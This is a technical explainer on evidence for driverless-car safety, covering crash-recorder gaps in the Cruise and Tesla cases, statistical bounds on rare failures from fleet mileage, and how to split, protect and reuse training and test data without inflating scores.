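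If the theory is correct, the recorders needed at least 4 minutes and 7 seconds of backup power. A car's recorder needs much less if it only has to save its buffer. The example fleet's drive takes 40 seconds to save a raw clip, but only 0.4 seconds if the clip is already compressed. Either kind of recorder needs enough independent power to finish saving the event. An auditor can find other early stops by comparing the recorder's running time with the vehicle's.

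### Recordings that existed but did not reach investigators

A recording can be missing even when the recorder worked. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car ran over her and stopped, then pulled forward about 20 feet, dragging her underneath. Cruise, citing an analysis by the engineering firm Exponent, says the software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, so the car tried to pull over instead of making an emergency stop.

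Cruise (2024) filed a report by Quinn Emanuel, a law firm it had hired, reconstructing what Cruise staff knew about the crash. Within minutes, they had a 14-second video that ended before the car dragged the pedestrian. The full 45-second video from nine cameras was ready at 2:14 the next morning, but nobody was notified until 6:28, after the system had processed the rest of the car's data. An engineer had already worked out from other data that the car had moved with the pedestrian underneath.

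More than 100 Cruise employees had been told about the dragging before that day's meetings with officials. Cruise planned to let the full video "speak for itself" and didn't mention the dragging in its first briefing of NHTSA, where connection problems interrupted the video. The company continued to show journalists a version that stopped at the impact.

Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead regulators. Cruise later accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of providing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence NHTSA's investigation, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. The company agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. It had sent NHTSA the full video the day after the crash, but its written report left out the dragging. Cruise's admission is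 stronger evidence than the law firm's conclusion, because the firm was working for Cruise and did not interview the regulators.

The car had recorded the dragging, so better triggers would not have helped. But the software could have labelled the early video as 14 seconds of a 45-second recording. A recorder should attach the start and end times of the full recording to every extract, so that viewers know part of the recording is missing.

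In *Benavides v. Tesla*, the parties disputed what happened to the car's data. In April 2019, a Tesla on Autopilot crashed in Key Largo, Florida, while its driver was looking for a dropped phone. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injured her boyfriend. Electrek (2025), which is highly critical of Tesla's conduct, reports that the car sent sensor video and other data to the company's server within about three minutes.

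Thadani and Siddiqui reported in *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash* that the car then marked its own copy for deletion. For years, Tesla said it didn't have the data. In 2024, an expert for the plaintiffs recovered the file from a copy of the car's computer, along with confirmation that Tesla had received it. Testimony from Tesla's Autopilot team indicated that someone had probably deleted the server copy, but the company later said in court that the data had been on its servers all along.

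Tesla's lawyer called the company's handling of the data "clumsy" but denied any impropriety. He argued that the data helped Tesla by showing that an attentive driver would have had time to react. The plaintiffs' lawyers argued that Tesla had deliberately deceived investigators, and that the same data showed the car failing to warn the driver. The judge found insufficient evidence that Tesla had intentionally withheld the data, but ordered the company to pay the cost of recovering it.

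In August 2025, the jury found Tesla 33% liable and awarded $243 million against it. The judge upheld the verdict in February 2026 (Insurance Journal, 2026). The appeal was still pending in July, when a business group filed a brief supporting Tesla (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc*, 2026).

The confirmation on the car's computer proved that Tesla had received the file. A recorder should keep a permanent index separate from the recordings. The index should list every file with its time and checksum (a short code that changes if the file does), along with each upload and deletion. Because the index contains no images, the developer can keep it after deleting a clip for privacy reasons. An auditor could then tell whether a trigger never fired, an upload failed or someone deleted the recording.

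## Estimating from fleet exposure how often novel conditions occur

The engineer who traced the false braking to polished tankers listed polished buses as an untested case. Suppose that a year passes and no clip shows the car braking falsely behind a polished bus. This doesn't prove that it never happens, but it limits how often it can happen, as long as she knows the triggers' recall and the fleet's exposure, the hours of driving in which the event could have occurred. (All figures for the example fleet in this section are illustrative.)

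### The rule of three

If an event has a constant rate of λ per hour and occurrences are independent, the chance of none in n hours is e^(−λn). The engineer looks for the rate at which that chance is 5%:

e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = −ln(0.05) ÷ n ≈ 3 ÷ n.

If the fleet records no events in n hours of driving, the 95% upper bound on the event rate is about 3 ÷ n per hour, because at any higher rate a period that long without events would be less than 5% likely. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The fleet drives 600,000 hours a year, so a year without events puts the upper bound at one per 200,000 hours. A single event would raise the bound to about 4.7 ÷ n, or one per 126,000 hours.

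These bounds assume that the triggers capture every occurrence. If recall is 80%, a year of 600,000 hours without clips counts as only 480,000 hours, and the bound rises to once per 160,000 hours. If recall is estimated from a test at between 67% and 89%, the analyst should use the lower figure, which gives a bound of once per 134,000 hours.

If she doesn't know the recall, the triggered clips give no bound on the rate. The random clips still give one, but they cover only 133 hours a year, so they show only that the rate is at most once per 44 hours.

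### How many miles it takes to compare a car with human drivers

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report from the research organisation RAND, applied the same reasoning to road deaths. In 2013, there were 1.09 deaths for every 100 million miles driven in the United States. Driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, which is 3 divided by that rate, to show with 95% confidence that their rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover that distance, and the example fleet would need about 18 years at the same speed.

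Kalra and Paddock present this figure as a minimum. It assumes that nobody dies, that every mile carries the same risk and that the human rate is known exactly, although that rate had fallen from 1.73 in 1994. In *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle Reliability?*, a post on a system-safety mailing list, Thomas (2016) added that the cars must drive "under the same range and frequency of conditions" as the human drivers.

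Showing that the cars are better than human drivers takes far more driving. If h is the human rate and r is the cars' true rate, the approximate requirement is

miles = r × (2.49 ÷ (h − r))².

The constant 2.49 combines 95% confidence with an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement. If the cars are 20% better, the formula gives 11 billion miles. The formula divides by the square of the difference between the rates, so the required mileage rises steeply as the difference shrinks, reaching 215 billion miles for a 5% improvement.

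The formula approximates the number of deaths with a bell curve, which is inaccurate when there are few crashes, according to *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020). The inaccuracy matters little in the 20% case, in which about 99 deaths would occur, but it matters for large improvements. The formula can't be right for cars that are 80% better, because it gives 177 million miles, fewer than the 275 million needed with no deaths. An exact calculation gives about 580 million.

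Waymo has now reached this range, reporting 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. The table compares Waymo's results with Kalra and Paddock's requirements for showing a 20% improvement.

| Outcome | Miles needed for a 20% improvement | Waymo's rate compared with human drivers | Is the mileage enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash with any reported injury | 161 million | 82% lower | Yes |
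| Crash in which any airbag deploys | Not calculated | 82% lower | Yes |
| Crash with a serious injury or death | Not calculated | 95% lower: about 3 crashes instead of 58 | Yes |
| Death | 11 billion | Not published separately | No |

Waymo says it doesn't yet have enough miles for a statistically significant result on deaths. Human drivers would have about three deaths over the same distance at the 2013 national rate. Results for a single city can also be inconclusive. Waymo lists no serious-injury crashes in Atlanta, but human drivers would have had only about two over the same mileage, so cars only as safe as human drivers would still have about a 15% chance of having none.

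The comparison depends on matching Waymo's cars with human drivers. Waymo adjusts the human rates for where its cars drive and, for crashes with any injury, for unreported crashes. It leaves out freeways and can't adjust for time of day. The latest peer-reviewed study it cites covers 56.7 million miles. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out of Arguments* reports that the study found 85% fewer suspected serious injuries.

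IIHS, an American safety institute funded by insurers, found a smaller but still large difference in its independent analysis, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Over about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, Waymo's rate of crashes that a person would typically report to the police was 68% lower than that of human drivers. In Austin the rate was 4% higher, but the sample was small. IIHS couldn't calculate rates for other companies because they don't publish their mileage.

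Even a very low crash rate is weak evidence of how often a car misreads an unfamiliar scene, because none of these figures include errors that cause no crash, such as driving past a stopped school bus without hitting anyone.

### The share of driving not yet seen

The rule of three works only for an event the engineer can name. To estimate what share of the fleet's driving occurs in conditions nobody has seen yet, she can use a method that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing.

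Suppose reviewers sort a month's 2,000 random clips by type of condition, and 14 types appear in exactly one clip each. If the engineer sets aside any one clip and looks for its type among the other 1,999, she will find it unless the clip is one of those 14. The next random clip therefore has about a 0.7% chance (14 ÷ 2,000) of showing a type that isn't in the collection.

The algebra gives the same answer. If type j makes up a share pⱼ of driving, the chance that N random clips miss it and the next one shows it is pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)^N. Adding this up over all types gives the unseen share of driving. The expected number of types that appear exactly once in N + 1 clips is

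sum of (N + 1) × pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)^N,

which is N + 1 times the unseen share. For a large N, the difference between N and N + 1 hardly matters, so

unseen share ≈ number of types seen exactly once ÷ N.

In the example fleet, 0.7% of driving is 350 hours a month. The estimate is rough. If six other types appear exactly twice, its 95% interval is about 0.2% to 1.2%. The calculation works only if the clips are chosen at random, and it doesn't show how many unseen types there are or whether any of them are dangerous.

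A discovery curve plots the number of types found against the number of clips reviewed. Its slope is the chance that the next clip shows a new type, so after 2,000 clips the fleet's curve is rising by about one type per 143 clips. To predict how many new types another 2,000 clips will add, the engineer can use the counts of types seen once, twice, three times and so on:

14 − 6 + 3 − 2 + 1 = 10.

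The curve flattens as reviewers use up the easier discoveries, and the subtraction reflects this. Predictions become unstable much beyond a doubling of the data, because later terms grow quickly and depend on very small counts.

The result also depends on how finely the reviewers define a type. The table shows how the same 2,000 clips might look under three definitions.

| Example of a type | Types found | Types seen exactly once | Estimated unseen share |
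|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian partly hidden | 40 | 1 | 0.05% |
| Pedestrian mostly hidden by a carried object | 300 | 14 | 0.7% |
| Pedestrian mostly hidden by a pale mattress, at dusk, on a dry road | 1,500 | 1,200 | 60% |

If every clip had its own type, the unseen share would be 100%, however long the fleet drove. The engineer should therefore define the types before she looks at the counts, based on differences that could change the detector's behaviour. Painted and polished tankers should be separate types because only the polished ones caused false braking. She can't compare this month's curve with last month's if a colleague has split half the types since then.

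### Koopman's heavy-tail argument

A discovery curve can flatten while much of the work remains. Philip Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in *The Heavy Tail Safety Ceiling* (2018) that finding and fixing one problem after another may never make a driverless car safe enough, because very rare conditions can be so numerous that together they cause much of the risk. Statisticians call such a distribution heavy-tailed.

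In two hypothetical fleets that each operate for 600,000 hours a year, a condition that the software handles badly occurs once per 1,000 hours, or 600 times a year.

| | Few conditions | Heavy tail |
|---|---|---|
| Number of problem conditions | 10 | 100,000 |
| Rate of each | Once per 10,000 hours | Once per 100 million hours |
| Different conditions met in a year | All 10 | About 598 |
| Problem encounters a month before any fixes | 50 | 50 |
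| Problem encounters a month after fixing everything found | 0 | 49.7 |

In the second fleet, engineers fix almost 600 problems, but the cars are hardly any safer. The fleet would take about 115 years to encounter half of the conditions even once.

A much larger fleet would shorten the wait. Tesla claims its cars drive 500 years a day, and at that rate they would encounter half of the conditions in about 16 days. The recorder would still have to save each encounter, and engineers would have to recognise and fix 50,000 different problems. They may need fewer fixes than that, because one fix can cover many conditions. Training a detector on people behind mattresses, for example, may also help it with wardrobes and large paintings. How far fixes generalise is an empirical question, and it matters more than the number of fixes.

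Koopman concludes that a vehicle must also recognise when it is in an unfamiliar situation and respond safely. On-board novelty scores could help with this, although they have so far performed only modestly on real roads.

### Combining road evidence with earlier confidence

Kalra and Paddock's calculation uses only the miles driven. Developers normally have other evidence, such as simulations and design checks. Bayesian inference can combine this evidence with road data by starting from a prior, a probability distribution that expresses what an assessor believes before the test. But an assessor can rarely justify a complete distribution, and when there are few or no failures, the details of the prior largely determine the result.

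*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) uses conservative Bayesian inference to avoid this problem. The assessor states only a confidence θ that the death rate is no higher than a demanding engineering goal ε. Of the many priors consistent with that statement, the method uses the one that gives the lowest posterior confidence.

Suppose the assessor wants to show that the rate is at most p, which is higher than ε. In the worst case, a car that meets the goal has a rate of exactly ε, and any other car has a rate just above p. Such a car is too dangerous, but it is as hard as possible to tell apart from a good one. After n miles without a death,

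odds that the rate is at most p ≈ θ ÷ (1 − θ) × e^(n(p − ε)).

Zhao and colleagues take the human rate as p and a rate 100 times lower as ε. An assessor who starts with 90% confidence has odds of 9 to 1. Reaching 95% confidence requires odds of 19 to 1, so the road test only has to multiply the odds by about 2.1. That takes 69 million miles, a quarter of RAND's 275 million. If she starts with 10% confidence, the test has to multiply the odds by 171, which takes 476 million miles.

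The saving comes entirely from the initial confidence. An assessor who started at 95% wouldn't need to drive at all. Zhao and colleagues suggest that strong initial confidence could come from a simple safety system, such as one that stops the car, if it contains no learned component and engineers can verify it by conventional methods. In the mailing-list post *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, one of the researchers behind this approach defends using such evidence, arguing that nobody would develop a vehicle without first taking many precautions, but concedes that strong claims remain hard to prove.

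Failures greatly increase the mileage this method requires. After a single death, an assessor with 90% initial confidence would need 3.9 billion miles to show a rate of 0.41 deaths per 100 million miles. The method also can't support a claim stricter than the engineering goal, however many miles the cars drive, because the assessor's initial belief doesn't cover lower rates.

### Failures that come in clusters

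The calculations so far assume that each hour or mile is an independent trial. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, explain why this assumption can fail. A sudden change in driving conditions may cause a car to make several mistakes in a row, and an initial error can corrupt the software's internal state and make further errors more likely.

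Suppose false braking behind polished buses comes in clusters of ten, because several of the fleet's cars follow the same bus route on a sunny morning. A year without events then limits the rate of clusters to once per 200,000 hours, but individual events could occur as often as once per 20,000 hours.

Weather has a similar effect. If the false braking occurs only in freezing fog and the city has three such days a year, the fleet gathers about 5,000 relevant hours. The bound is then once per 1,700 hours of driving in freezing fog. An engineer who quotes once per 200,000 hours of driving assumes that next winter will have no more freezing fog than the last.

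Salako and Zhao found that assuming independence doesn't always make a claim too optimistic. In some of their scenarios, a test with no failures justified less confidence than a test with a few. A plausible explanation is that a system whose failures are rare but arrive in long runs could produce a perfect record, while a few isolated failures would be evidence that the system isn't of this kind.

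Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, study a safety monitor that can intervene when it shouldn't or fail to intervene when it should. They show that when a log records only the number of failures and not their type, even an assessor who tries to be cautious can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions. A safe outcome after braking also doesn't show that the braking was necessary. To judge that, an analyst has to use the inputs recorded before the intervention to reconstruct what would have happened without the braking.

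### A new city or a new software version

The rate of failures in a given condition is the product of two numbers:

failure rate = encounters per hour × chance of failure in each encounter.

A new city mainly changes the encounter rate. A dairy region has more milk tankers than a port, for example, so the engineer has to measure the rate again. The old evidence on how the detector responds to a polished tanker may still be useful if the light and the vehicles are similar.

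Zhao and colleagues calculate how much new driving a move to a second city requires after 69 million miles without a death in the first. The amount depends on how confident the assessor is that the second city is no more dangerous.

| Confidence that the new city is no worse | Further miles without a death |
|---|---|
| 100% | None |
| 99% | 19 million |
| 80% | 170 million |

At 80%, the requirement is higher than the 69 million miles for the first city because the assessor's initial belief is weaker. For the first city, she started with 90% confidence that the car met the engineering goal, but for the second she believes only that it is probably no worse. The same table applies to a new software version that is probably no worse than the old one.

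Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, let the assessor state her initial confidence for both the old and new settings. In their example, a car moves from winter to summer driving in the same city, and 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure replace about 120 summer ones. They report that the winter evidence raises the guaranteed minimum confidence from 84% to about 90%. Those levels appear too high, because a prior that satisfies all their stated conditions gives only 83% without the winter evidence and 85% with it. The size of the benefit therefore needs checking.

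A software update changes the chance of failure in each encounter and can affect every condition at once. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) states that a test supports a reliability claim only for the version tested, and that each new version needs some road testing. If the example fleet updates its software every month, each version drives only 50,000 hours. A month without events then limits the rate to once per 17,000 hours, not once per 200,000. An update can also change the recall of any trigger that uses the detector's outputs.

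For known conditions, replaying recorded data can recover much of the lost evidence. If the fleet has saved raw clips of 1,200 encounters with polished tankers over a year, the engineer can run the new detector on all of them. If it fails on none of them, the upper bound on its chance of failure is 3 ÷ 1,200, or 0.25% per encounter. At two encounters per 1,000 hours, that is one failure per 200,000 hours, the same bound that a year of driving without failures would give. This bound applies only to tankers, and it holds only if the developers didn't train the detector on those clips.

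Waymo instead pools the miles from all its software versions. It argues that splitting them up would reduce statistical power, and that researchers also pool several manufacturers' systems when they study automatic emergency braking. Pooling is reasonable for measuring the service's overall effect so far, but it can't show that the latest version is as safe as the average. Waymo assesses each release separately before it goes into service.

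A falling failure rate doesn't solve the problem either. Zhao and colleagues point out that reliability can improve over many versions and then drop with the latest one, and that a forecast from past data would miss the drop until the next failure. They also warn against treating the rate of driver takeovers as a measure of safety, because drivers may pay less attention as the software improves and miss moments when they should take over.

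Developers can limit the risk by releasing a new version in stages. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) describes Bishop and colleagues' argument that such "confidence bootstrapping" is inevitable, because nobody can prove the required safety before the cars are in use. Salako and Muhammad explain that each period of safe operation supports a cautious prediction for the next, and the developer expands the fleet accordingly. If the example fleet first installs an update on 50 vehicles, a month without a failure only puts an upper bound on the failure rate of about once per 830 hours. But at that rate, the 50 vehicles would average 3 failures a month, compared with 60 for the whole fleet.

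## Adding field recordings to training without spoiling test sets

The example fleet's 1,200 tanker clips could test a new detector or teach it about tankers, but no clip can do both. Developers should decide which purpose each recording will serve before anyone sees how a model performs on it. Otherwise, they may end up testing mostly on clips the model already handles well. (All figures for the example fleet in this section are illustrative.)

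### Splitting by place, drive and date

A 20-second clip contains 600 frames from each camera. If software assigns frames to training and testing at random, nearly every test frame will have been taken a fraction of a second before or after a training frame from the same camera. Assigning whole drives to one set or the other prevents this, but different drives can cover the same street, and a model that memorised the street in training can still recognise it in testing. All recordings of the same place therefore have to go in the same set as well.

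The engineers of the example fleet divide the city into districts about 3 kilometres across and randomly reserve enough of them to cover 15% of the fleet's driving. Every clip from a reserved district goes to the test group, whatever it shows and whether it was selected by a trigger or at random. A car at 50 km/h covers about 280 metres during a 20-second clip, so some clips cross a border between the groups. The engineers exclude those clips from both training and testing.

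Clips from the same snowy morning look much alike in every district, so the engineers also reserve one week in each quarter and train on nothing recorded during it. They test the detector on clips from those weeks in the training districts to measure how well it handles new days on familiar streets, which is most of the fleet's work. Clips from the reserved districts are used to measure how well it handles unfamiliar streets, which matters more if the company plans to expand to another city.

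Near-copies can still end up in both the training and test sets, for instance if the same advertising poster hangs all over the city. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes checking for them with perceptual hashing, which turns each image into a short code that barely changes when the image changes slightly. If a training image and a test image have nearly the same code, the engineer should delete the training image. Deleting the test image would change the mix of scenes in the test set, so its random clips would no longer represent ordinary driving.

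She then locks the test set. She stores a checksum of its file list, keeps its labels where the training team can't read them, and logs every evaluation with the model version, the reason for it and any decision that followed.

Under EASA's concept paper, applicants should use separate, independent datasets for training, validation (tuning the model) and testing. ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification on AI safety in road vehicles, covers the whole life of a dataset and lists independence between datasets as a safety-related property. Developers still have to decide what counts as independent when a fleet's vehicles pass the same corner every day.

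### How much geographic overlap inflates a score

In *Localization Is All You Evaluate*, Lilja, Fu and colleagues (2024) measured what happens when developers split data by time but not by place. They studied online mapping, in which a model uses a car's current sensor data to draw the lane dividers, road edges and crossings around it. The nuScenes and Argoverse 2 datasets keep each driving sequence on one side of the split, but the recording cars often returned to the same streets.

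The table shows the overlap and the scores of one model, MapTRv2. The score is an average precision out of 100, which counts a predicted line as correct if it is close enough to the true one.

| | nuScenes | Argoverse 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Validation samples within 5 metres of a training sample | 79.4% | 45.0% |
| Test samples within 5 metres of a training sample | 85.5% | 41.9% |
| Score with the original split | 72.7 | 65.3 |
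| Score with separate areas of the same cities | 26.2 | 55.2 |
| Average score in cities or large districts left out of training | 21.4 | 45.5 |

In one example, a model trained on the original split drew a side road that no camera could see, apparently because it had memorised the map of that place during training.

Lilja and colleagues also quadrupled the number of nuScenes training images by adding frames from between the usual ones. This raised MapTRv2's score by up to 24.9 points with the original split, but by at most 0.7 with the geographic split. If a fleet records the same streets every month, its model's test scores could likewise rise steadily with almost no improvement in new places.

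The new split changed the test scenes as well as the training data, so part of the drop could come from a harder test. *Don't Test Where You Trained* (Poh, Rösch and Stiller, 2026) avoided this problem. It studied NAVSIM, a benchmark for models that plan a car's path, where 89.6% of test scenes lie within 4 metres of a training scene. It trained each model once on the original training set and once on a geographically separate one, then compared both versions on the same 7,941 scenes, which neither had seen in training.

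| Model | Original training set | Geographically separate training set |
|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 87.5 | 81.4 |
| Latent TransFuser | 81.0 | 77.2 |
| DrivoR | 93.2 | 89.7 |
| Ego-MLP, which has no cameras or other external sensors | 64.3 | 62.8 |

The loss occurred mainly where the original training set included a drive past the same spot. DiffusionDrive lost 6.9 points at those places and 0.7 elsewhere. The share of scenes in which it scored zero, for instance by leaving the road, rose from 5.4% to 10.6%. Ego-MLP can't recognise a place, so its small loss roughly indicates how much the other differences between the training sets matter.

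Studies disagree on whether planners memorise locations. Löwens, Funke and Condurache (2026), in *Driving on Memory*, removed Pittsburgh from DrivoR's training data and found no drop in its Pittsburgh score on a newer version of the benchmark, which adds artificially rendered views. Poh and colleagues repeated the experiment with DiffusionDrive and Latent TransFuser on recorded scenes, and both models lost about 11 points in Pittsburgh. The models and tests differed, so the results can both be right.

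Löwens and colleagues found another weakness in the benchmark. They replaced DrivoR's camera images with stored features from earlier drives past the same place, so the planner had data about the road and its own motion but not the current traffic. It still scored 91.1, compared with 93.7 with cameras. The benchmark is therefore a poor test of how a planner handles a mattress in the road. An engineer can run a similar check on her own test set and add harder scenes if the planner scores nearly as well without camera images.

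Newer datasets split recordings by location from the start. In *The Road Ahead in Autonomous Driving*, Schwarzkopf, Immel and colleagues (2026) present KITScenes, which covers three German cities. They chose whole areas for validation and testing, and kept test scenes more than 50 metres from all training and validation scenes. They withhold the maps of the test areas and of a fourth city, Stuttgart, for future competitions. But the split left the validation set with more summer recordings than the other sets, so its roads are drier.

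*Evolutionary Physics-Informed Temporal Fusion for Lane-Change Intention Prediction* (2025) divides two collections of traffic recordings by location, so the final test set shares no locations with the training set. But the validation set is a fifth of the samples from the training locations, so tuning may still favour a model that has memorised those locations.

### Tests built from past failures

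A test set built from one model's mistakes is biased against that model, even if the training and test data are cleanly split. Suppose models A and B each fail on 5% of clips, independently of each other. Out of 10,000 clips, each model fails on 500, including 25 that both fail on. On a test built from A's 500 failures, A scores 0% and B scores 95%, although they are equally good. A test built from B's failures would reverse the result.

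This can make retraining look far more successful than it is. If A is the detector now in the cars and B is its replacement, B appears to have fixed 475 of 500 known failures, even if the new training data taught it nothing. In practice, a new version repeats many of the old one's mistakes, but even if B repeated half of A's failures, it would appear to have fixed the other 250, and the test would miss B's 250 new failures.

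A fleet can produce such a test by accident, because many triggers start a recording when the detector in the car makes an error. Adding B's failures to the test makes it fair for comparing A and B, since each then fails on 500 of the 975 clips. But a third, equally good model whose failures are independent of theirs would score 95% on the same test and seem far better than both.

The engineer should therefore calculate the headline error rate from random clips and report the error rate on mined clips separately for each condition. She should also find the mined clips in ways that don't depend on either detector's output, such as text searches, staged scenes or the tanker classifier.

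If she has only clips that the old detector's errors triggered, she can add a control by retraining the old design on the old data with a different random starting point and counting how many of the known failures disappear. If the control fixes 30% of them and the new release fixes 80%, only the 50-percentage-point difference is evidence that the new data helped.

### How repeated use wears out a test

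Even a fair test becomes less reliable as a team uses it to make decisions. Suppose a team tries 20 versions of a detector on 1,000 random clips, and every version has a true error rate of 5%. Chance gives the measured rates a standard deviation of about 0.7 percentage points. If the versions make independent errors, the lowest measured rate will typically be below 4%. The team could then report that it has cut errors by about a quarter, although the detector has not improved.

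Cynthia Dwork and colleagues showed a more extreme case in their 2015 paper on the reusable holdout. They generated data with random labels, so no classifier could be right more than half the time on new examples. When they used an ordinary held-out set to help choose the classifier's inputs, the classifier scored about 63% on that set.

Thresholdout is software that sits between the analyst and the held-out data. It compares a model's score on the training data with its score on the held-out data. If the two are close, it returns only the training score. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the held-out score with random noise added. The analyst finds out when a model has overfitted but learns little about individual held-out examples, so she can use the same data for many more questions.

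In 2019, Benjamin Recht and colleagues checked whether years of reuse had made test scores on ImageNet, a large image-recognition dataset, misleading. They built a new test set by following the original procedure. Models' accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new set, but their ranking barely changed. The researchers attributed most of the drop to slightly harder images rather than to reuse. A heavily reused test set may therefore still rank models correctly while giving a misleading error rate.

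A team should retire a test set immediately if someone has used its individual clips to fix the model. It should also replace the set when a model does clearly better on it than on fresh random clips, or when traffic has changed, as it did when the canopied scooters arrived. The example fleet collects about 300 random clips a month in its reserved districts, enough for a new headline test of 3,600 clips every year. The team can still use the old clips to check that known problems haven't returned.

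Places are harder to replace, because once the engineers have trained on a district, they can't use it as an unfamiliar one unless they train a new model from scratch without it. They should therefore reserve more districts than they need at first and keep some unused for later years.

### Choosing training clips to match a test

Some recent methods use information about the test to decide what to train on. Chang, Shen and colleagues, in *Test-Time Coverage*, a 2026 paper from Nvidia, start with unlabelled videos from the test set. A model captions each video, and software breaks the captions into short statements, such as "pedestrian crosses crosswalk". The share of each statement L in the test videos becomes the target p*(L). The method then adds training clips one at a time, each time choosing the clip that most reduces

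mismatch = sum over all statements of p*(L) × ln(p*(L) ÷ p(L)),

where p(L) is the statement's share in the selected clips. For example, suppose the target contains equal numbers of "pedestrian crosses" and "road is wet". A selection split 90:10 has a mismatch of 0.51, and one split 60:40 has a mismatch of only 0.02.

Chang and colleagues tested the method on Navhard, a set of difficult NAVSIM scenes. With as much training data as Navtrain, an existing set that people had curated by hand, they obtained these scores:

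| Selection method | Score on Navhard |
|---|---|
| Random | 20.15 |
| SSE, which removes clips with similar meaning | 23.45 |
| Coreset, which maximises variety | 23.63 |
| Test-Time Coverage | 24.42 |
| Curated by hand (Navtrain) | 24.70 |

The gain over random selection is large, but methods that never look at the test set also achieve most of it. The researchers also captioned the same Navhard videos on which they later scored the model. They didn't use the videos' labels, so the result is a fair measure of how well a model can do on these scenes if its developers know roughly what they contain, but weaker evidence about scenes nobody has captioned. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't capture extremely rare cases that are missing from both the test set and the language model's general knowledge.

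Clips with similar content may also come from the same streets, so part of the gain could be the kind of memorisation that Poh and colleagues found. The paper also compares several settings by their Navhard scores. Giving extra weight to rare statements raised the score to 26.15, but the researchers left this out of their main results. A developer who chose that setting because of its score would need a fresh test to measure the benefit.

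*Scaling-Aware Data Selection for End-to-End Autonomous Driving Systems* uses a model's scores to guide the selection of training clips. The method sorts clips into groups, for instance by city, and trains briefly on two small samples from each group. It uses these pilot runs to estimate how quickly the score would rise with more clips from each group, then chooses the mix accordingly. The researchers evaluate on a set called navtest, which they correctly describe as a validation set because its scores guide the selection. A final error rate would have to be measured on another set.

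The example fleet can match its training data to the conditions it drives in without using the test set. Its random clips from the training districts show how common each condition is, and the selection method can use the clips' images and labels, along with route plans, weather records and written safety requirements. It should never use the labels, scores or failures from the locked test set, and it can use the test images only if the developers limit their claims to those scenes.

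### Retraining without losing old conditions

More training data can make a model worse. In the scaling study, after 2,000 clips chosen for uncertainty were added, the model still scored lower than before and left the drivable area more often. It improved only with 4,000 clips.

Keeping the old data in the training set is a simple precaution. In Chang and colleagues' city experiment, a planner trained on clips selected for one city scored 20.23 there. When the researchers added clips selected for a second city and trained again on both sets, the planner's score rose to 21.94 in the first city, and it scored 38.11 in the second.

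Systems called data engines automate much of this cycle. AIDE, published in 2024, used a captioning model to find objects that its detector hadn't been trained to detect, searched for similar images, labelled them automatically and retrained the detector. It then checked the new version on a variety of scenes, and people reviewed the results. Automation reduces the work in each round, but it also makes it easier to run many rounds against the same test.

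Developers can reduce the number of rounds by fixing related problems together. Chang, Shen and colleagues, who also wrote the test-coverage paper, argue for this in *Position* (2026). They cite a 2023 crash in which a Tesla hit a parked fire engine, and a 2025 test in which a Tesla hit child-sized dummies near a stopped school bus. They assume that Tesla had fixed only the fire-engine problem because they know of no further reports of such crashes, but the lack of known reports is weak evidence.

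Their mathematical model has M problem scenarios in K equal groups, and each round reveals one scenario at random. If a fix for a single scenario works with probability r and a fix for a whole group works with probability g, the expected number of rounds is

one scenario at a time: (M ÷ r) × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/M)

one group at a time: (K ÷ g) × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K).

With 1,000 scenarios in 50 groups, r = 0.8 and g = 0.4, fixing scenarios one at a time takes about 9,400 rounds, while fixing them by group takes about 560. But the model assumes that a successful group fix solves every problem in the group and that retraining never brings an old problem back. An engineer can check the first assumption by leaving every wardrobe out of an experimental training set and testing whether a detector trained on people behind mattresses can also detect people behind wardrobes.

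She checks the second by comparing the old and new releases on the same clips. Suppose the example fleet retrains its detector on people hidden by carried objects. The table shows how many clips each version fails on. The control is again the old design, retrained on the old data.

| Test | Clips | Old release | Control | New release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random clips from reserved districts | 3,600 | 36 | 37 | 34 |
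| Pedestrians hidden by carried objects | 72 | 43 | 36 | 11 |
| Posters that show people | 400 | 4 | 5 | 22 |

The new detector finds far more hidden pedestrians. The control also finds a few that the old detector missed, as expected by chance, because the old detector's errors triggered some of the recordings. But the new detector also mistakes more posters for people, which could cause false braking. The random clips show almost no change because hidden pedestrians and these posters are both rare in ordinary driving.

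A clip-by-clip comparison shows that the new release is clearly worse on posters. It fails on 19 poster clips that the old one handled and succeeds on only one that the old one failed. If the two were equally good on poster clips, a split at least this uneven would occur about once in 25,000 comparisons. On the random clips, the new release fixes 9 failures and introduces 7, a difference that could easily be chance.

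The engineer therefore holds back the release. She adds poster clips from the training districts, keeps all the earlier data, retrains and runs the three tests again. She also logs the rerun as another use of the poster test. If the team needs many more attempts to pass it, she will have to collect new poster clips for the test before she can trust the result.
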